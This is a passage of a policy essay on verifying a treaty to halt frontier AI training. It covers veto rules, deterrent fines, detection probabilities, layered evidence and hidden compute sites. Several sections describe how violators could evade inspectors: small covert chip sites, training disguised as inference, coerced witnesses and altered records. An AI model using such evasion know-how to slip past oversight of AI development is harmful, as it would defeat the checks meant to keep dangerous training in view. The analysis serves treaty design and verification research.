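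The draft AI treaty has the same flaw. Under the procedure Scher and colleagues propose, a country that suspects another must notify it. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation isn't enough, the executive council can order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions." But either the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself, just as it could veto a challenge inspection. A forbidden run on 10,000 H100s would also take less than five days, so it could finish before the accused had to explain itself.

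The draft avoids the veto by letting countries act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy its data center. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

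Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and, probably rightly, that no treaty could stop a country from defending itself anyway. But the draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a small overrun could give a rival grounds to attack. The attack would have to be "necessary and proportionate," but the country planning it would be the first to judge whether it was. The council would review the attack afterwards, and an attacker that sat on the council could presumably veto an adverse finding.

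A panel of technical experts from several countries would judge the facts better. It could publish a finding within two days of an inspection, and the finding would stand unless the council rejected it unanimously. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule for trade disputes. Neither the United States nor China could block a finding alone, though either could still ignore it.

### What would deter a company or a government

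For a private company, the fisheries rule carries over with one change. Officials can confiscate a catch, but a company may have copied its model abroad before they arrive. If the copy keeps its full value, cheating stops paying only when

*pF* + *C* ≥ *V*

Suppose a forbidden model would be worth $1 billion to its developer and the run costs $1.4 million, roughly the price of renting 1,000 H100s for a month. The smallest deterrent fine would be:

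| Chance of detection | If officials seize every copy | If a copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 26% | $2.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 90% | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

The billion-dollar value is only an illustration, but the run costs so much less that the developer has little to lose from a failed attempt. The toothfish crew spent most of its revenue on the voyage, so confiscation threatened it much more. Seizing the model helps most when detection is already good, which is another reason to catch a run before it ends.

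Few companies could pay a fine of $20 billion, and raising a fine beyond what a company owns doesn't deter it any further. The threat of prison might deter executives whom a corporate fine would not. Authorities could also confiscate all the chips that belong to the offender's corporate group. Losing only 1,000 hidden H100s would cost the group about $30 million, but if it owned a million H100s, losing them all would cost it about $30 billion. Authorities could do this only if the register named the chips' beneficial owner.

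No court can impose a comparable fine on the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on defeating verification, because the benefits of breaking the agreement may look very large. If a government expects a forbidden model to give it a lasting military advantage, a fine of any size might fail to deter it.

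The main penalty would be that the other side resumes its own work. Gan's model of a pause includes this. In an example with invented values, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, before paying for monitoring. A country that breaks out secretly and succeeds gets 3.2, and an open race leaves each with 1.0. Discovery in time turns the breakout into a race, so the chance of discovery needed for deterrence is

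(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent

That is far from certainty, but the threat also has to be credible. A country that discovers a breakout must prefer racing to waiting while its rival moves ahead. Gan shows that it may not if a race is very dangerous. With an 80 percent chance of catastrophe from a race, the leading country would rather wait, so no amount of monitoring deters its rival. In that scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. Sanctions and the loss of access to chips and AI services would be useful here because a government could impose them without starting the race it fears.

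### Discovery before the run ends

Deterrence can fail, so the inspectorate also has to stop people who try anyway. If it has a 5 percent chance of discovering a forbidden run in any month, the chance of discovering it within *m* months is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

That gives about a 5 percent chance of catching a one-month run, 26 percent for six months, 46 percent for a year and 71 percent for two years. A 90 percent chance of catching a six-month run would require raising the monthly chance from 5 to about 32 percent. For a one-month run, the monthly chance would have to be 90 percent.

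Fisheries officers don't face this deadline because most violators fish illegally again. A clam digger who made 200 illegal trips in a year, with a 0.2 percent chance of being caught on each, would have a 33 percent chance of being caught at least once. A developer may need only one run, and if inspectors discover it a month late, the model already exists.

A fish stock can also absorb some losses. Illegal fishing made up about 6 percent of lobster landings in Massachusetts, and the fishery carried on. Scher and colleagues, however, write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once." If ten groups attempted a breakout and inspectors had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten would be 35 percent.

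But "even once" refers to superintelligence, and the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the largest runs of 2025. A hidden run just above the ceiling would violate the treaty, but at the start it would probably produce nothing more capable than the models anyone could download. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years on 1,000 H100s, and over that time even a 5 percent monthly chance of discovery adds up to 99 percent. On 10,000 H100s, the run would take just under ten months, with a 39 percent chance of discovery. On 100,000, it would take a month, with a 5 percent chance unless the site's size revealed it.

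The low ceiling thus gives the inspectorate a margin for error, which is a strong argument for setting it low. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve, and nobody knows how large a run has to be to become dangerous.

Gan uses a different deadline, the time until a country working in secret catches up with the frozen frontier. In the main example this is 12 months at the start of the pause. But the 32 percent chance of discovery that deters a breakout would still let one succeed 68 percent of the time if a government tried it. To keep the chance of success below a tolerated level β, inspectors need

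discoveries per month ≥ ln(1/β) ÷ months available

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the left side is the average rate at which monitoring would uncover a continuing violation. Limiting a breakout's chance of success within 12 months to 5 percent requires a rate of 0.25 a month, nearly eight times the rate needed for deterrence. In the example, neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056 a month, and at that rate a breakout would still succeed about half the time.

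As both countries add chips, the deadline in Gan's example falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years. If the lagging country had as much computing capacity as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the outset, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures all depend on assumptions about how fast AI research proceeds. Whatever the pace, deterring an attempt is different from stopping one, and a treaty should state which of the two its monitoring has to achieve.

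### What more layers of evidence add

Baker and colleagues propose to reach a high chance of detection by combining their six layers of evidence. If layer *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of exposing a violation in time and the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

Six layers that each work 30 percent of the time would together succeed 88 percent of the time. The result is worse if they share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that something defeats every layer at once, and adjust the remaining odds so that each layer still works 30 percent of the time on its own:

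| Layers | Independent | 20% chance of a failure they all share | Always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| 6 | 88% | 75% | 30% |
| 12 | 99% | 80% | 30% |

With the shared weakness, going from six layers to twelve adds only five percentage points to the chance of detection, and no number of layers can push it above 80 percent. Removing the weakness from the six existing layers would add 13 points. An inspectorate should therefore spend some of its budget looking for causes of failure that its layers share before it buys more equipment.

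The government under inspection is the most likely cause of several detection methods failing together. It could threaten whistleblowers, coach the staff whom inspectors interview, and alter electricity records, much as the Soviet Union controlled both its whaling inspectors and its catch reports. Satellites, foreign intelligence, and the sales records of foreign chip makers are harder for the government to control, so each would improve detection more than another domestic source would.

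Layers also help only against the method a violator uses. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching misuse at a registered site but a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden site, a violator who knew these odds would use a hidden site and face a 10 percent chance of being caught.

Spreading a hidden run over several sites gives inspectors more chances to find it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers covert sites that each hold about 2,000 chips and draw 3.3 megawatts, inside industrial plants that already use a lot of power. It estimates that fewer than a thousand American plants are large enough for that load to be under a fifth of their total load. If a run needed ten such sites among 1,000 candidate plants, inspectors who always recognized a site when they visited it would have to visit about 260 plants at random for a 95 percent chance of finding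 at least one. If the run needed only one site, they would have to visit 950.

The draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would allow 40 visits in two years, which gives a 34 percent chance of finding one of the ten sites. Inspectors could improve that chance by starting with plants whose electricity use had changed. Negotiators could also raise the limit without any new technology.

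### Is the attainable chance good enough?

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US under secretary for science, argues that a comprehensive treaty would be futile. He thinks nuclear inspections work because weapons programs need special materials and large plants that inspectors can find. By his account, AI training has no comparable signature. Companies can buy the chips, anyone can read the research, and the work could be done in a bedroom or bunker. An outsider can't tell whether rented machines are training a 70-billion-parameter model or running a weather forecast.

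This is too strong for the runs that a halt would forbid. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach even the draft treaty's low ceiling, and 10,000 need cooling equipment that satellites can see. The claim about weather forecasts holds better for an observer outside the building than for an inspector with instruments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter can detect ordinary training hidden in declared inference. The strongest disguise tested needed 93 percent more computing and still escaped detection only about one time in seven after a day.

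Koonin's argument is much stronger for hidden sites of around 1,000 chips, which look like many ordinary buildings and can finish a training run at the ceiling in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out far larger sites if the owner actively conceals them.

Koonin also expects governments to cheat even if verification is fairly good because, in Koonin's view, nations comply only when they have to give up little to do so. The examples include climate agreements whose signatories missed their targets and bans on chemical and biological weapons that members violated. AI would be a harder case because a country that complied might fall behind militarily, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. Koonin adds that open democracies would comply visibly while closed states could pretend to, so a treaty would restrain the wrong side. Voters would also have to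 give up improvements in medicine and other fields while the halt lasted.

Koonin would rather the United States stay ahead, require its developers to keep records open to the government, prepare defenses against misuse, and negotiate narrow bans on uses such as designing biological weapons. Narrow bans would be easier to accept, but they do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control, which is the danger that worries most supporters of a halt.

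Supporters reply that redundancy can make up for imperfect methods. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, and concluded that states could eventually become confident that others were complying. They accept that this depends on further research, and their analysis leaves out the short runs that are hardest to catch. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a few years of research and testing would change than about what inspectors could do today.

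They differ more about what a government gains by cheating. Koonin treats a more capable model as a source of national power. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, so they call the incentive to cheat illusory. Gan's example can show how much depends on this. It assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when one country secretly goes ahead. Changing only that figure gives:

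| Chance of catastrophe after a secret breakout | Chance of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 15% | 39% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 34% | 0% |

Leaders who believed the risk was about a third would have no reason to break out, even if nobody was watching. The table depends on Gan's invented values, and in practice the leaders' beliefs about the risk would matter, not the true risk. But the table suggests that convincing evidence of danger, shared between governments, could increase compliance as much as a large improvement in detection. Such evidence would have little effect on a leader who was sure that the danger applied only to other countries' models.

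Governments could also give inspectors more time by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues note that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Over ten years, even a 5 percent monthly chance of discovery gives a 99.8 percent chance of catching the violator at least once. Scher and colleagues chose to let the chips keep running because people want the services the chips provide, and Koonin doubts voters would accept even this milder restriction for long.
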